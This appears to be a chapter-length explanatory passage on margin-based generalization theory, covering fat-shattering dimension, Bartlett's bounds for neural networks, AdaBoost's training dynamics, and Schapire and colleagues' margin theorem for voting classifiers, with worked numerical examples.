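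sᵢ (f(xᵢ) − rᵢ) ≥ γ for every i

The functions can pass above or below the levels in every combination, always by at least γ. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, written fat(γ), is the largest number of points for which this is possible.

For functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with slopes between −1 and 1, shattering two neighbouring points at scale 0.1 with both levels at zero requires some function to climb from −0.1 to 0.1 between them, which takes a distance of at least 0.2. Using different levels does not reduce this distance, because it shortens the climb for one function but lengthens it for the function with the opposite signs. At most six points fit, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so fat(0.1) = 6. Similarly, fat(0.01) = 51. The VC dimension is infinite, because functions with small enough wiggles around zero can give any finite set of points any labels.

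For hyperplanes through the origin with weight vectors of length 1, fat(γ) is at most R²/γ². The coin-tossing proof in the previous section covers the case where every level is zero. The bound also holds for other levels, because if they make the margin easier to reach for one choice of signs, they make it harder by the same amount for the opposite choice.

The definition uses the worst possible set of points, but the functions may be able to shatter far fewer of the points in a given sample. If all the inputs in the example above lay within 0.1 of either end of the interval, the functions could shatter only two of them at scale 0.1, instead of six. Antos and colleagues proved in 2002 that a margin bound remains valid, with slightly different constants, when the dimension measured on the training inputs replaces the worst-case dimension. They computed this measured dimension for votes over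 one-dimensional functions of limited slope. On 1,000 uniformly spread points, it was about 20% below the worst case at small margins, and it was lower still when the points were clustered. For functions of limited slope with multidimensional inputs, computing it exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

### Bartlett's theorem

Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...*, proved a margin bound for any class H of real-valued functions, with the sign of the output as the predicted label. The margin of an example is y·h(x), which for a weight vector of length 1 is the linear margin. For a scale γ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, every h in H satisfies with probability at least 1 − δ

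test error ≤ margin loss at γ + √( (2/n) ( d ln(50en/d) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ) ) ), where d = fat(γ/16)

Unlike the luckiness bound above, this one allows training examples with small or negative margins. These examples increase the margin loss but don't change the rest of the bound.

The proof adapts the 2n-point argument used to prove the VC bound. Anthony and Bartlett give the full proof, with slightly different constants, in *Neural Network Learning* (1999).

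Clipping replaces every output above γ with γ and every output below −γ with −γ. This does not change which examples have margins below γ or which have the wrong sign, but it confines the outputs to the interval from −γ to γ. On any single input, the three values −γ, 0 and γ then come within γ/2 of every possible output. A class with unbounded outputs would otherwise need infinitely many values to do this.

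**Comparison with a second sample.** The test error is unknown, so the proof replaces it with the error on n further examples that the learner never sees. Suppose the test error of some h exceeds its margin loss on the first sample by more than ε. Unless n is so small that the bound is trivial, there is at least an even chance that h's error on the second sample exceeds that margin loss by ε/2. The probability that some h has the first gap is therefore at most twice the probability that some h has the second. Since all 2n examples come independently from the same distribution, we can pair each example in the first sample with one in the second and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, without changing the probabilities. We can then hold the 2n examples fixed and treat the coin tosses as the only source of chance.

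On the 2n fixed inputs, each clipped function gives a list of 2n outputs. There may be infinitely many lists, but many are nearly the same. A cover at scale γ/2 is a finite set of these lists such that every function in the class differs from at least one of them by less than γ/2 on all 2n inputs. The covering number K is the size of the smallest cover for the worst choice of inputs. It generalizes the count of labelings in VC theory, because when functions output only 0 or 1 and the scale is below 1, the smallest cover has exactly one list for each labeling.

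The proof then replaces h with its nearest list in the cover. Wherever h makes a mistake, the list has a margin below γ/2, and wherever the list has a margin below γ/2, h has a margin below γ. So if h makes many mistakes on the second sample but has few margins below γ on the first, the list has many more margins below γ/2 on the second sample than on the first. This comparison uses the same threshold for the list on both samples and does not assume that h has wide margins on the unseen examples, which removes the difficulty that Vapnik's 1982 results left.

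**Apply Hoeffding's inequality.** For one fixed list, a pair of examples matters only if exactly one of the two has a margin below γ/2, and the coin decides which sample that one lands in. A surplus of ε/2 in the second sample is then like an unusually long run of heads, with probability at most exp(−nε²/8). The union bound over the K lists, together with the factor of two from the second sample, gives

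P(some h has test error above margin loss + ε) ≤ 2K exp(−nε²/8)

The proof still needs a bound on the covering number K. Alon, Ben-David, Cesa-Bianchi and Haussler had proved that ln K grows no faster than roughly d ln(n/d) ln n, where d is the fat-shattering dimension at a fixed fraction of γ. A finite fat-shattering dimension therefore keeps the covering number from growing exponentially with n, just as a finite VC dimension does for the number of labelings. Solving for ε gives a bound of the form stated above.

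Fixing γ in advance is unnatural, as Bartlett remarked, because the useful value depends on the examples. To cover every γ at once, one can apply the theorem at γ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with failure probabilities δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, dividing δ as structural risk minimization does. A learner who observes a margin of 0.3 then uses the bound for 0.25. Rounding down reduces γ by at most a factor of two, and the smaller failure probability adds only a logarithm of 1/γ under the root. The levels of this hierarchy all contain the same functions and differ only in the scale of measurement, so the margin can come from the training data even though the function class must not.

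### A million examples

For hyperplanes with R = 1 and γ = 0.5, d is the dimension at scale 1/32, which is at most 32² = 1,024. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the term added to the margin loss is

√( (2/10⁶) × 1,024 × 11.8 × 30.2 ) ≈ 0.85

Even if every training example has a margin of at least 0.5, half the largest possible value, the theorem guarantees only a test error below 85%. The later version by Anthony and Bartlett gives 84%. Reducing the added term to 0.1 would take about 127 million examples.

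The relevant order of magnitude is √(R²/γ²n), which is 0.002 here. The γ/16 scale and the two logarithms multiply it by more than 400. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* gives a tighter bound, and lists the constants in the bounds of Bartlett and of Shawe-Taylor's group as "1000 or unstated", against 9 or 18 for its own. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) settled how the bound for hyperplanes should depend on the margin.

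The theorem explains why the error need not grow with the dimension, but it does not predict the error of a classifier trained on a realistic sample. The bound of 0.85 is the same for a hundred coordinates as for 10¹⁶, and it approaches zero as the number of examples grows. The number of training mistakes alone cannot give this guarantee, because for some distributions the VC bound is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Bartlett's theorem gives a smaller bound by also using how far the outputs are from zero. He proved that this bound is also the best possible up to logarithmic factors for the classes he considered.

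### Networks with small weights

Bartlett's main application was neural networks. A sigmoid unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed, bounded S-shaped curve. A network of depth ℓ has ℓ layers of these units, each using the outputs of earlier layers. VC theory suggested that a network needs at least as many training examples as it has weights, but in practice networks often did well with far fewer.

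These networks were usually trained to minimize the squared difference between their output and the label ±1, and a small average squared error implies large margins on most examples. An output with a margin below γ is at least 1 − γ away from its label. If the average squared error on the sample is 0.01, at most 0.01/(1 − 0.5)² = 4% of the examples can therefore have margins below 0.5.

The remaining step is to bound the fat-shattering dimension of a network with many units. Bartlett's bound depends on the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each unit. If this sum is at most A for every unit, the bound does not depend on the number of units.

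The reason is a lemma that Andrew Barron attributes to the mathematician Maurey. Let f be a weighted average of functions from a set F, with positive weights, and suppose that every function in F has a root mean square of at most b over the sample inputs. Then for every k there are k functions in F, possibly with repeats, whose plain average has a root mean square difference from f of at most b/√k over those inputs.

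To prove this, we draw k functions independently at random from F, using the weights of f as probabilities. Each draw has expected value f and expected squared distance at most b² from f. Averaging the k draws divides the expected squared distance by k. Some set of k draws must have an average whose squared distance from f is no greater than the expected one, so a set with the required accuracy exists.

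The lemma fills one of the gaps in the committee argument of the opening section. Suppose a thousand voters have equal weights and each answers +1 or −1. Three members cannot approximate them well, and the lemma's error bound for three is 0.58. A committee of 100 can approximate them to within 0.1, and the same is true for a million voters. In a network whose output unit has weights of total size A, the error grows to A/√k. If A = 5 and the hidden units' outputs lie between −1 and 1, an accuracy of 0.5 takes 100 units, whether the network has ten thousand or ten million.

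This turns a count of networks into a much smaller one. If K lists cover the possible hidden units, then choosing k of them with repeats gives at most K^k combinations, which cover all the networks, however wide. A class that shatters d points needs a cover that grows exponentially with d, so a small cover forces d to be small. Up to logarithms and a constant, Bartlett obtained

fat of the network at scale γ ≤ (A²/γ²) × fat of the hidden units at scale γ/(32A)

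The same step applies to the hidden units, which are themselves weighted sums of the N input coordinates passed through a curve. If every coordinate lies between −B and B and the weights entering each hidden unit also have total size at most A, two applications give a dimension of about

B²A⁶ log N / γ⁴

The sixth power arises because the output layer contributes A² and the hidden layer contributes A⁴, as it must be accurate to a scale A times finer. For depth ℓ the exponents add up to 2 + 4 + … + 2ℓ, and the dimension is about

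B²(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)) log N / γ^(2ℓ)

where c is a constant. There is no limit on the number of units in any layer.

Bartlett published the full version in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998). For a two-layer network, the test error is at most an estimate based on the training sample plus A³√(log N / n), ignoring constants and smaller logarithms. With N = 100 inputs and n = 10,000 examples, this term is 0.02 for A = 1, 0.17 for A = 2 and 2.7 for A = 5. These figures are the same for ten hidden units as for 1,000, even though a network with 1,000 hidden units has 101,000 weights, about ten times the number of examples.

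Doubling A multiplies the number of examples needed by 64 in a two-layer network and by about a billion in a five-layer one. Modern networks have far more layers, so margin bounds for them need other measures of size.

### Weight decay and early stopping

The result gave a reason for two common practices in training networks. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective. Early stopping starts from small weights and ends training before they grow much. Bartlett showed that the same division of δ makes the bound hold for all values of A at once, so one can choose the network that minimizes it. This amounts to minimizing an error on the sample plus a penalty that rises with the weights. On this account, both practices limit the network's capacity without removing any units.

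He offered this as a plausible explanation, provided that networks that do well in practice have small weights. The 1996 paper contains no measurements of trained networks. Weight decay also differs from the penalty in the theorem, since it usually acts on the sum of squared weights instead of the sum of absolute values. The difference matters in a wide network, because the squares of 10,000 weights of 0.01 sum to 1 but their absolute values sum to 100. Antos and colleagues examined a one-dimensional case with a limit on the squares, and their bound on the dimension in that case depends on the number of units.

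### A vote is a two-layer network

A voting classifier corresponds to a network whose hidden units are the base classifiers and whose output weights are the voting weights. The vote margin uses weights divided by their total, which sets A to 1. It is then the margin of a network whose output unit only adds its weighted inputs.

Base classifiers answer only +1 or −1, so whenever they shatter a set of points they do so with a full 1 to spare. Their fat-shattering dimension at any scale up to 1 is therefore just their VC dimension d. Bartlett's inequality for one layer limits the dimension of the class of all votes at scale θ to about d/θ², and his margin bound becomes

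test error ≤ margin loss at θ + a term of order √(d/(θ²n))

again up to constants and logarithms. If the base classifiers have VC dimension 10, the threshold is 0.5 and there are 10,000 examples, the square root is 0.063. It is 0.063 for a vote among five base classifiers and for a vote among five million.

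## Why did boosting seem to contradict the theory of overfitting?

Unlike Bartlett's bound for voting classifiers, the bound in the first theory of boosting grew with the number of base classifiers, which implied that boosting for many rounds would overfit. Several people who ran the algorithm in the mid-1990s found that it usually didn't.

### How AdaBoost works

In 1988 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learning algorithm that does only slightly better than guessing could be used to build an accurate classifier. Schapire proved a year later that it could. Freund then found a more efficient method, but its user had to know the advantage β of the base classifiers beforehand, which is rarely possible. In 1995 Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost, which does not require knowing β. "Ada" is short for "adaptive", because the algorithm adapts to the error of each base classifier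 (Freund and Schapire, 1999, *A Short Introduction to Boosting*).

AdaBoost keeps a weight on every training example. The weights always add up to 1, and each starts at 1/n. Every round t has four steps:

1. A base learning algorithm chooses a base classifier h_t that does well on the weighted examples.
2. AdaBoost computes the weighted error ε_t, the total weight of the examples that h_t gets wrong.
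3. It gives h_t the vote weight α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t).
4. It multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^(α_t) and that of every other example by e^(−α_t), then divides all the weights by their sum, Z_t.

After T rounds, the final classifier outputs the sign of f(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x). A base classifier h_t with weighted error 0.5 gets the coefficient α_t = 0, one with error 0.3 gets 0.42, and one with error 0.1 gets 1.10.

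Step 4 amounts to dividing the weights of the misclassified examples by 2ε_t and all others by 2(1 − ε_t). The misclassified examples then hold exactly half the total weight, so h_t does no better than chance on the new weights, and the next round needs a different rule.

Boosting concentrates weight on hard examples, some of which are hard because their labels are wrong. In Freund and Schapire's *A Tutorial on Boosting*, the heaviest examples from a set of transcribed phone calls include one labeled as a question about rates, though the caller said only "hello".

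### Three rounds by hand

*Adaboost (Adaptive Boosting) Homework* uses ten points on a line, at 0 through 9, with the labels + + + − − − + + + −. The input is the number of previous days of rain, and the label is whether people play baseball. The base classifiers are decision stumps, trees with a single split. Here, a stump predicts + on one side of a threshold and − on the other. No stump classifies more than seven of the ten points correctly.

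In round 1, the stump that predicts + below 2.5 is wrong at 6, 7 and 8. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote weight is 0.42. The weight of each misclassified point rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.6 = 0.167, and the weight of each other point falls to 0.1/1.4 = 0.071.

**Round 2.** The best stump now predicts + below 8.5. It misclassifies points 3, 4 and 5, whose weights total 0.214, so its vote weight is 0.65.

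In round 3, the stump that predicts + above 5.5 makes four mistakes, more than either earlier stump, but they fall on the four points with the least weight. Its weighted error is 0.182 and its vote weight is 0.75, the largest of the three.

Dividing the vote weights by their sum, 1.83, gives shares of 0.23, 0.36 and 0.41. Each point is misclassified by exactly one stump, so its margin is 1 minus twice that stump's share.

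| Points | Label | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Weight in round 3 | Stump that is wrong | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | + | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | third | 0.18 |
| 3, 4, 5 | − | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 | second | 0.29 |
| 6, 7, 8 | + | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 | first | 0.54 |
| 9 | − | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | third | 0.18 |

All ten margins are positive, so the training error is zero, although no single stump has an error below 0.3. The algorithm can continue because the best stump on the new weights has an error of 0.19. The smallest margin falls in some rounds, but it is 0.26 after six rounds and 0.32 after thirty. It approaches one third, the value it would have if the three stumps had equal shares.

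### Why the training error falls

In each round, the weight of an example (x, y) is multiplied by exp(−α_t y h_t(x)) and divided by Z_t. After T rounds it is therefore

exp(−y f(x)) / (n Z₁Z₂…Z_T)

Since the weights add up to 1, the average of exp(−y f(x)) over the training examples equals the product Z₁Z₂…Z_T. If the final classifier gets an example wrong, y f(x) is at most 0 and the exponential is at least 1. For every other example it is still positive. The fraction of mistakes therefore cannot exceed the average, which gives

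training error ≤ Z₁Z₂…Z_T

The sum Z_t is ε_t e^(α_t) + (1 − ε_t) e^(−α_t). AdaBoost's vote weight is the value of α_t that makes this as small as possible, namely 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)). If β_t is the advantage in round t, so that ε_t = ½ − β_t, the bound becomes

training error ≤ √(1 − 4β₁²) × … × √(1 − 4β_T²) ≤ exp(−2(β₁² + … + β_T²))

If the weighted error is 0.3 in every round, each factor in the bound is 0.917. On 10,000 examples, the bound falls below 1/10,000 after 106 rounds, so the training error must then be zero. Base classifiers with a weighted error of 0.49 would also reach zero training error, within about 46,000 rounds. The bound is loose. For the ten points, it is still 0.58 after three rounds, when the training error is already zero.

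### A bound that counts rounds

To bound the test error as well, Freund and Schapire treated the final classifier as a member of the class of all weighted votes over T base classifiers. If the base classifiers have VC dimension d, the VC dimension of this class is at most

2(d + 1)(T + 1) log₂(e(T + 1))

which is roughly proportional to Td. The resulting bound, up to constants and logarithms, is

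test error ≤ training error + a term of order √(Td/n)

For d = 10, the formula gives a VC dimension of at most 532 after 5 rounds and about 250,000 after 1,000. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the VC bound from the opening section limits the gap between test and training error to 0.66 after 5 rounds and is vacuous from round 15 on.

The theory suggested the usual pattern of overfitting, in which the test error falls while the training error is falling, then rises as further rounds add complexity without improving the fit. The user would then have to stop in time, either by choosing the number of rounds T that minimizes the bound or by testing on held-out examples. However, a vacuous bound does not prove that the test error rises.

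Overfitting of this kind does occur. *Explaining AdaBoost* (Schapire, 2013) gives the example of boosted stumps on the Cleveland heart-disease dataset, where test error drops at first and then rises. But Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes had already observed, when boosting decision trees, that test error often does not rise. Ross Quinlan and Leo Breiman saw the same and pointed out that it contradicted the prediction. In some runs, test error even kept falling long after training error had reached zero.

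### The letter experiment

Schapire and colleagues examined this behavior on the "letter" dataset, which contains 20,000 images of capital letters in 20 fonts. The dataset's creator randomly distorted each image and reduced it to 16 measurements. Schapire and colleagues trained on 16,000 images and tested on the other 4,000. Their base learner was C4.5, Quinlan's program for building decision trees, which classify an input through a sequence of questions about its measurements.

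A single C4.5 tree misclassified 13.8% of the test images. Breiman's bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote, reduced the error to 6.6% with 1,000 trees. AdaBoost with 1,000 trees reached 3.1%.

With 26 possible labels, the vote margin is the weight of the votes for the correct letter minus the weight of the votes for the most popular wrong letter. The table combines the error rates with the margins, including the smallest margins, which Schapire gives in the lecture slides *Boosting: Foundations and Algorithms*.

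| Boosting rounds | Training error | Test error | Training examples with margin at most 0.5 | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 8.4% | 7.7% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.3% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.1% | 0 | 0.55 |

Five trees already classify every training image correctly. The vote of 1,000 trees fits the sample no better and is about 200 times larger, with more than two million nodes for 16,000 examples. Both Occam's razor and the round-counting bound favor the five trees, but the five trees make 336 mistakes on the test images and the 1,000 trees make 124.

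The training error does not reflect what changes between round 5 and round 1,000. Schapire and colleagues showed the change with margin distribution graphs, which plot the margin loss at every threshold from −1 to 1. At round 5 the curve starts to rise at a threshold of 0.14 and reaches 7.7% at 0.5, so more than 1,200 images get the right label by only a modest majority. At round 100 the curve stays at zero until 0.52.

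The timing is consistent with the margin explanation. Most of the improvement in both columns comes before round 100. After that, the smallest margin grows by only 0.03, and the test error falls by 0.2 percentage points, or eight images, a drop that could be due to chance. But this is a single run, and two quantities can improve together without one causing the other.

### Boosting, bagging and output codes

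To broaden the comparison, Schapire and colleagues added two smaller datasets and a third voting method. The "satimage" dataset has 4,435 training and 2,000 test examples of satellite measurements in six classes. The "vehicle" dataset has 423 training and 423 test examples, taken from silhouettes of four model vehicles. The voting method is a variant of Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri's output codes. In each round, it splits the labels at random into two groups and trains a classifier to predict which group an example belongs to. The classifier's prediction counts as one vote for every label in the predicted group.

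With C4.5 trees, boosting and bagging both ended up classifying at least 99% of the training examples correctly on all three datasets, but boosting had the lower test error each time. Bagging gave as many as half of the examples a margin of 1, meaning that every tree classified them correctly, but it left many more examples than boosting did with margins near zero. Boosting raised the small margins while lowering the large ones, and its largest margins stayed well below 1. The same thing happened with the ten points on a line, where four points had a margin of 1 after two rounds and none had more than 0.54 after three.

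Output codes produced curves shaped like those of boosting, but with lower margins overall. This is expected because any wrong label shares a group with the correct one about half the time, so the margin could not be much above one half even if every tree were right.

This last case shows that margins from different methods are hard to compare directly. Schapire and colleagues also point out that the trees C4.5 grows can differ greatly in size from one method to another, and larger trees need larger margins to give the same guarantee.

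The size of the base classifiers matters even more in the experiments with stumps. A stump rarely gets more than half of its answers right when there are 26 classes, so Schapire and colleagues used a version of boosting in which each stump names a set of plausible labels. Boosting cut the training error far below that of one stump but could not produce large margins. The researchers suggest that the small margins probably do little harm because stumps are much simpler than full trees. This explanation is consistent with their theory, but the graphs do not test it separately.

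### Why AdaBoost raises the margins

The weight formula explains AdaBoost's behavior after the training error reaches zero. An example's weight is proportional to exp(−y f(x)), where y f(x) is its margin times the sum of the vote weights. Examples with the smallest margins therefore always get the most weight, even when the vote already classifies them correctly.

Schapire and colleagues turned this into a theorem by extending the proof for the training error. An example has a margin of at most θ when y f(x) ≤ θ(α₁ + … + α_T), which is the same as

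exp(θ(α₁ + … + α_T) − y f(x)) ≥ 1

As before, the fraction of such examples is at most the average of the exponential on the left. That average is Z₁Z₂…Z_T multiplied by exp(θ(α₁ + … + α_T)). Inserting the formulas for Z_t and α_t gives

margin loss at θ ≤ the product over all rounds of 2√( ε_t^(1−θ) (1 − ε_t)^(1+θ) )

At θ = 0 this is the bound on the training error.

Now suppose that every base classifier has an advantage of at least β and that θ is below β. Each factor is then largest when ε_t = ½ − β, where its square is (1 − 2β)^(1−θ) (1 + 2β)^(1+θ). The margin loss shrinks exponentially if this is less than 1, or equivalently if its logarithm is negative:

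ln(1 − 4β²) + θ ln((1 + 2β)/(1 − 2β)) < 0

The second term grows with θ, so it is enough to check θ = β. With u = 2β, expanding both logarithms as power series gives −(u² + u⁴/2 + u⁶/3 + …) for the first term and u² + u⁴/3 + u⁶/5 + … for the second. The u² terms cancel, and every later term of the first series is larger in absolute value than its counterpart in the second, so the sum is negative.

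With a weighted error of 0.3 in every round, β is 0.2. At θ = 0.1 each factor is

2√(0.3^0.9 × 0.7^1.1) ≈ 0.956

and 100 rounds bring the bound down to 0.011. At most about 1% of the training examples can then have a margin of 0.1 or less. At θ = 0.2 the decline is much slower, to 78% after 100 rounds and 9% after 1,000. At θ = 0.3 the factor is above 1 and the theorem gives nothing.

In the ten-point example, the weighted error settles near 0.19, so β is about 0.31. The theorem guarantees that every margin eventually exceeds any threshold below 0.31, and the actual limit is 0.33.

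In practice the weighted error tends to rise over the rounds as the weight shifts to harder examples, and it may approach one half. The bound remains useful if the error rises slowly enough, but Schapire and colleagues left open when that happens. They also gave an example in which AdaBoost overfits badly. Each base classifier in it either gives every point the same label or gives a single point the opposite label from all the others. These rules are very simple, with a VC dimension of only 3, because none of them can split four points two against two.

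A vote over such rules can still fit any sample. For each of the n training examples, the vote includes one rule that gives the example's label at that point and the opposite label everywhere else, and one constant rule that always gives the example's label. At every training example the correct label wins by 2 votes out of 2n, a margin of 1/n, or 0.0001 for a sample of 10,000. At any other point the votes cancel, so the classifier has learned nothing about new inputs. The boosted trees on the letter data also have zero training error, but their smallest margin is 0.55.

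## How does the 1998 theorem bound a vote without counting the voters?

The boosted trees and the vote over one-point rules both fit their samples perfectly, but their margins are very different. Schapire and colleagues proved a bound on the test error that depends on the margins but not on the number of voters.

### The theorem

Let H be a finite set of base classifiers, and let f(x) be a weighted vote over them whose weights sum to 1, so that y f(x) is the vote margin. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every such vote and every threshold θ above 0 satisfy

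test error ≤ margin loss at θ + O( √( (ln n · ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n ) )

Here O(…) means "at most a constant times", and the constant is the same for every problem.

The number of voters T does not appear in this formula. The bound holds for all votes at once, however the learner found the weights, so it covers bagging and votes built by hand as well as AdaBoost. A separate result, given in the previous section, shows that AdaBoost drives the margin loss down if the base classifiers keep a large enough advantage. The bound also holds for all thresholds at once, so the learner can look at the margins first and then pick the threshold that gives the smallest bound.

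### A random committee

A slightly weaker version of the theorem follows from Bartlett's work on networks with small weights. The direct proof needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, and it begins by replacing the vote with a random committee.

Treat the vote weights as probabilities and draw k base classifiers independently, allowing repeats. Let g be their plain average. A voter with a share of 0.35 fills about 35% of the seats on average. On any input, each member answers +1 or −1 with expected value f(x), so the expected value of g(x) is also f(x). Hoeffding's inequality for answers of ±1 limits the chance that g(x) lands above f(x) by more than θ/2 to

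exp(−kθ²/8)

and the same limit applies to landing below f(x) by θ/2 or more. Suppose the vote has a margin of 0.5 on some example, which means that 75% of the weight is right. With 106 members, the chance that the committee's margin on that example is 0.25 or less is at most 3.6%.

**From the vote to the committee, on new examples.** If f gets a new example wrong, its margin there is at most 0. Either the committee's margin on that example is at most θ/2, or the committee has landed above the vote by more than θ/2. Averaging over the random draw of the committee gives

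test error of f ≤ average over g of P(margin of g ≤ θ/2 on a new example) + exp(−kθ²/8)

**From new examples to the training sample.** Take one fixed committee and one fixed threshold. The fraction of training examples on which the committee's margin is at most θ/2 is an average of n zeros and ones, so the chance that it falls short of the true probability by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). There are at most |H|^k committees. The margin of a committee with k members can take only k + 1 values, so no more than k + 1 thresholds need separate treatment. By the union bound, the chance that any committee fails at any threshold is at most

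(k + 1) |H|^k exp(−2nε²)

Outside this event the inequality holds for every committee, so it also holds for the average over committees.

The last step relates the committee's training margins to the vote's. If the committee's margin on a training example is at most θ/2, then either the vote's margin is at most θ, or the committee's margin is at least θ/2 below the vote's. The average fraction of such training examples is therefore at most the margin loss of f at θ plus another exp(−kθ²/8).

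To let the learner choose k freely, the proof gives each k the failure probability δ/(k(k + 1)), as in structural risk minimization. Adding up the pieces gives an explicit bound, valid for every vote, every θ and every k:

test error ≤ margin loss at θ + 2 exp(−kθ²/8) + √( ln( k(k + 1)² |H|^k / δ ) / 2n )

A larger committee follows the vote more closely, which shrinks the exponential term, but there are more such committees, which increases the square root. Schapire and colleagues choose

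k = (4/θ²) ln(n/ln|H|), rounded up

The exponential term is then at most 2√(ln|H|/n), and the square-root term is close to √(2 ln|H| ln(n/ln|H|) / (θ²n)), which together give the theorem.

### Where the voters drop out

The proof counts classifiers only in the union bound, where it counts committees of k base classifiers, with k depending on θ, n and |H|. The original vote determines only the probability of drawing each base classifier for a committee, so, as in Maurey's lemma, a vote over more classifiers doesn't need a larger committee.

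This argument returns indirectly to Occam's razor from the opening section, because the margin θ determines how short a description can be while staying faithful to the vote. If H has a million members, naming one takes about 20 bits. For θ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the committee has 106 members and takes about 2,100 bits to write down, far fewer than the 10,000 needed to list the labels of the sample. A rule that short can't fit 10,000 labels by accident. For θ = 1/8, the argument fails because the committee needs 1,686 members and about 34,000 bits, more than the labels themselves.

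The proof also closes a gap in the committee sketch, which assumed large margins on most examples even though the learner can measure margins only on the training sample. For new examples, the proof needs only to show that the committee rarely has a comfortable margin when the vote is wrong.

Averaging over random draws of the committee lets the proof apply Hoeffding's inequality to each example separately. Without the averaging, a single committee would have to stay close to the vote on both the training sample and unseen inputs.

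Schapire and colleagues also describe a more general argument, which works for any class of real-valued functions. The cover in Bartlett's proof must match every function closely on all 2n inputs. They allow a "sloppy" cover, whose match may be poor on a small fraction of the inputs. If K is the size of the smallest cover with accuracy θ/2 that fails on at most a fraction ε/8 of 2n inputs, then

P(some f has test error above margin loss at θ + ε) ≤ 2K exp(−nε²/32)

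Random committees provide such a cover for votes. For any vote, some committee of about (2/θ²) ln(2/ε) members is within θ of it on all but a fraction ε of the inputs, and this size does not depend on the number of inputs. Sloppy covers also improve Bartlett's bound for networks by logarithmic factors.

The proof ignores two groups of examples, and subtracting either group would lower the bound. The first consists of new examples that the vote gets right although the committee's margin is at most θ/2. The second consists of training examples where the committee's margin exceeds θ/2 although the vote's margin is at most θ. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, keep both groups and obtain a sharper result.

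### Infinitely many base classifiers

Decision trees that compare measurements with arbitrary cut-offs form an infinite set, and the count |H|^k is then useless. The second theorem replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension d of H. For n ≥ d ≥ 1, again with probability at least 1 − δ and for every vote and every θ,

test error ≤ margin loss at θ + O( √( (d ln²(n/d) / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n ) )

Only the middle step of the proof changes. A set H of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways, so k members drawn from it can produce at most (em/d)^(dk) combinations of answers on those points. This number takes the place of |H|^k. Instead of the union bound, the proof uses Luc Devroye's refinement of the 1971 inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which counts the labelings of m = n² points. The explicit bound is

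test error ≤ margin loss at θ + 2 exp(−kθ²/8) + √( ( dk ln(en²/d) + ln(4e⁸k(k + 1)²/δ) ) / 2n )

with k = (4/θ²) ln(n/d), rounded up. One of the two logarithms in the theorem comes from the size of the committee and the other from the count of labelings.

For d = 10, θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the added terms come to 1.04 with 10,000 examples, 0.42 with 100,000 and 0.16 with a million. The older bound, which depends on the number of rounds, is vacuous after 1,000 rounds even with a million examples, because the class of possible votes may have a VC dimension of about 250,000. If every training margin is above 0.5, the margin bound with a million examples is 0.16 whether there are 1,000 rounds or a million.

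### How loose the bound is

The next table gives the sum of the added terms in the explicit bound for a finite H with a million members and δ = 0.01.

| Threshold θ | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | 1.15 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 1/20 | 2.77 | 1.01 | 0.36 |

At θ = 1/2 and 10,000 examples, the exponential terms contribute 0.07 and the square root 0.27. Even if every training margin is above one half, the theorem guarantees only that the test error is below 35%. Choosing the best committee size k, about 128, lowers the total only to 0.34. The individual steps are loose: in the example above, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance to 3.6%, but the exact chance is under half a percent.

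Schapire and colleagues say their bounds are "too loose to give practical quantitative predictions". For a finite H, they say the bounds become meaningful only at tens of thousands of examples, and they report that AdaBoost performs much better than the bounds predict.

A rough count shows how large the gap is for the letter experiment. The 1,000 trees have more than two million nodes, so each has about 1,000 splits. Each of the 16 measurements is a whole number from 0 to 15, so there are 16 × 15 = 240 possible splits at each node. With the tree shapes and leaf letters included, ln|H| is about 10,000, and the sample has only 16,000 examples. At θ = 0.5, a committee needs at least 23 trees to bring the exponential terms below 1, and with 23 trees the square root is already 2.7. Reducing the added terms to 0.1 would take more than 100 million examples, even without the extra terms for 26 labels.

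The theorem therefore cannot guarantee any error rate in the experiment it was meant to explain. Schapire and colleagues instead claim to explain the shape of the curves. If the trees in all rounds come from the same set H, the margin loss is the only part of the bound that changes from round to round. At θ = 0.5 it falls to zero between rounds 5 and 100, when most of the drop in test error also occurs, while the bound that counts rounds rises. This pattern supports the margin explanation only if the true error depends on the margins in roughly the way the bound does, with much smaller constants, and the proof does not establish that.

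Schapire and colleagues hoped for tighter bounds but doubted that a "perfect" theory could predict the error accurately for every base learner and every source of examples, because any practical problem has structure in its data and its base learner that such a general theory leaves out. They suggested looking for better functions of the margins, other statistics of the sample, and quantities that predict the error well on most datasets even without a proof.

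### When voting does overfit

Together, the theorem and the result on AdaBoost's margins imply that boosting can do badly only if there are too few examples for the complexity of the base classifiers, or if the base classifiers' weighted errors rise towards one half too quickly. Schapire and colleagues call this description incomplete because boosting often succeeds even where neither theorem gives a guarantee.

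The one-point rules of the previous section fall under the second case. Their VC dimension is 3, so with a million examples, θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the added terms are about 0.1. If the bound is still too large to be useful, the margin loss must be the reason.

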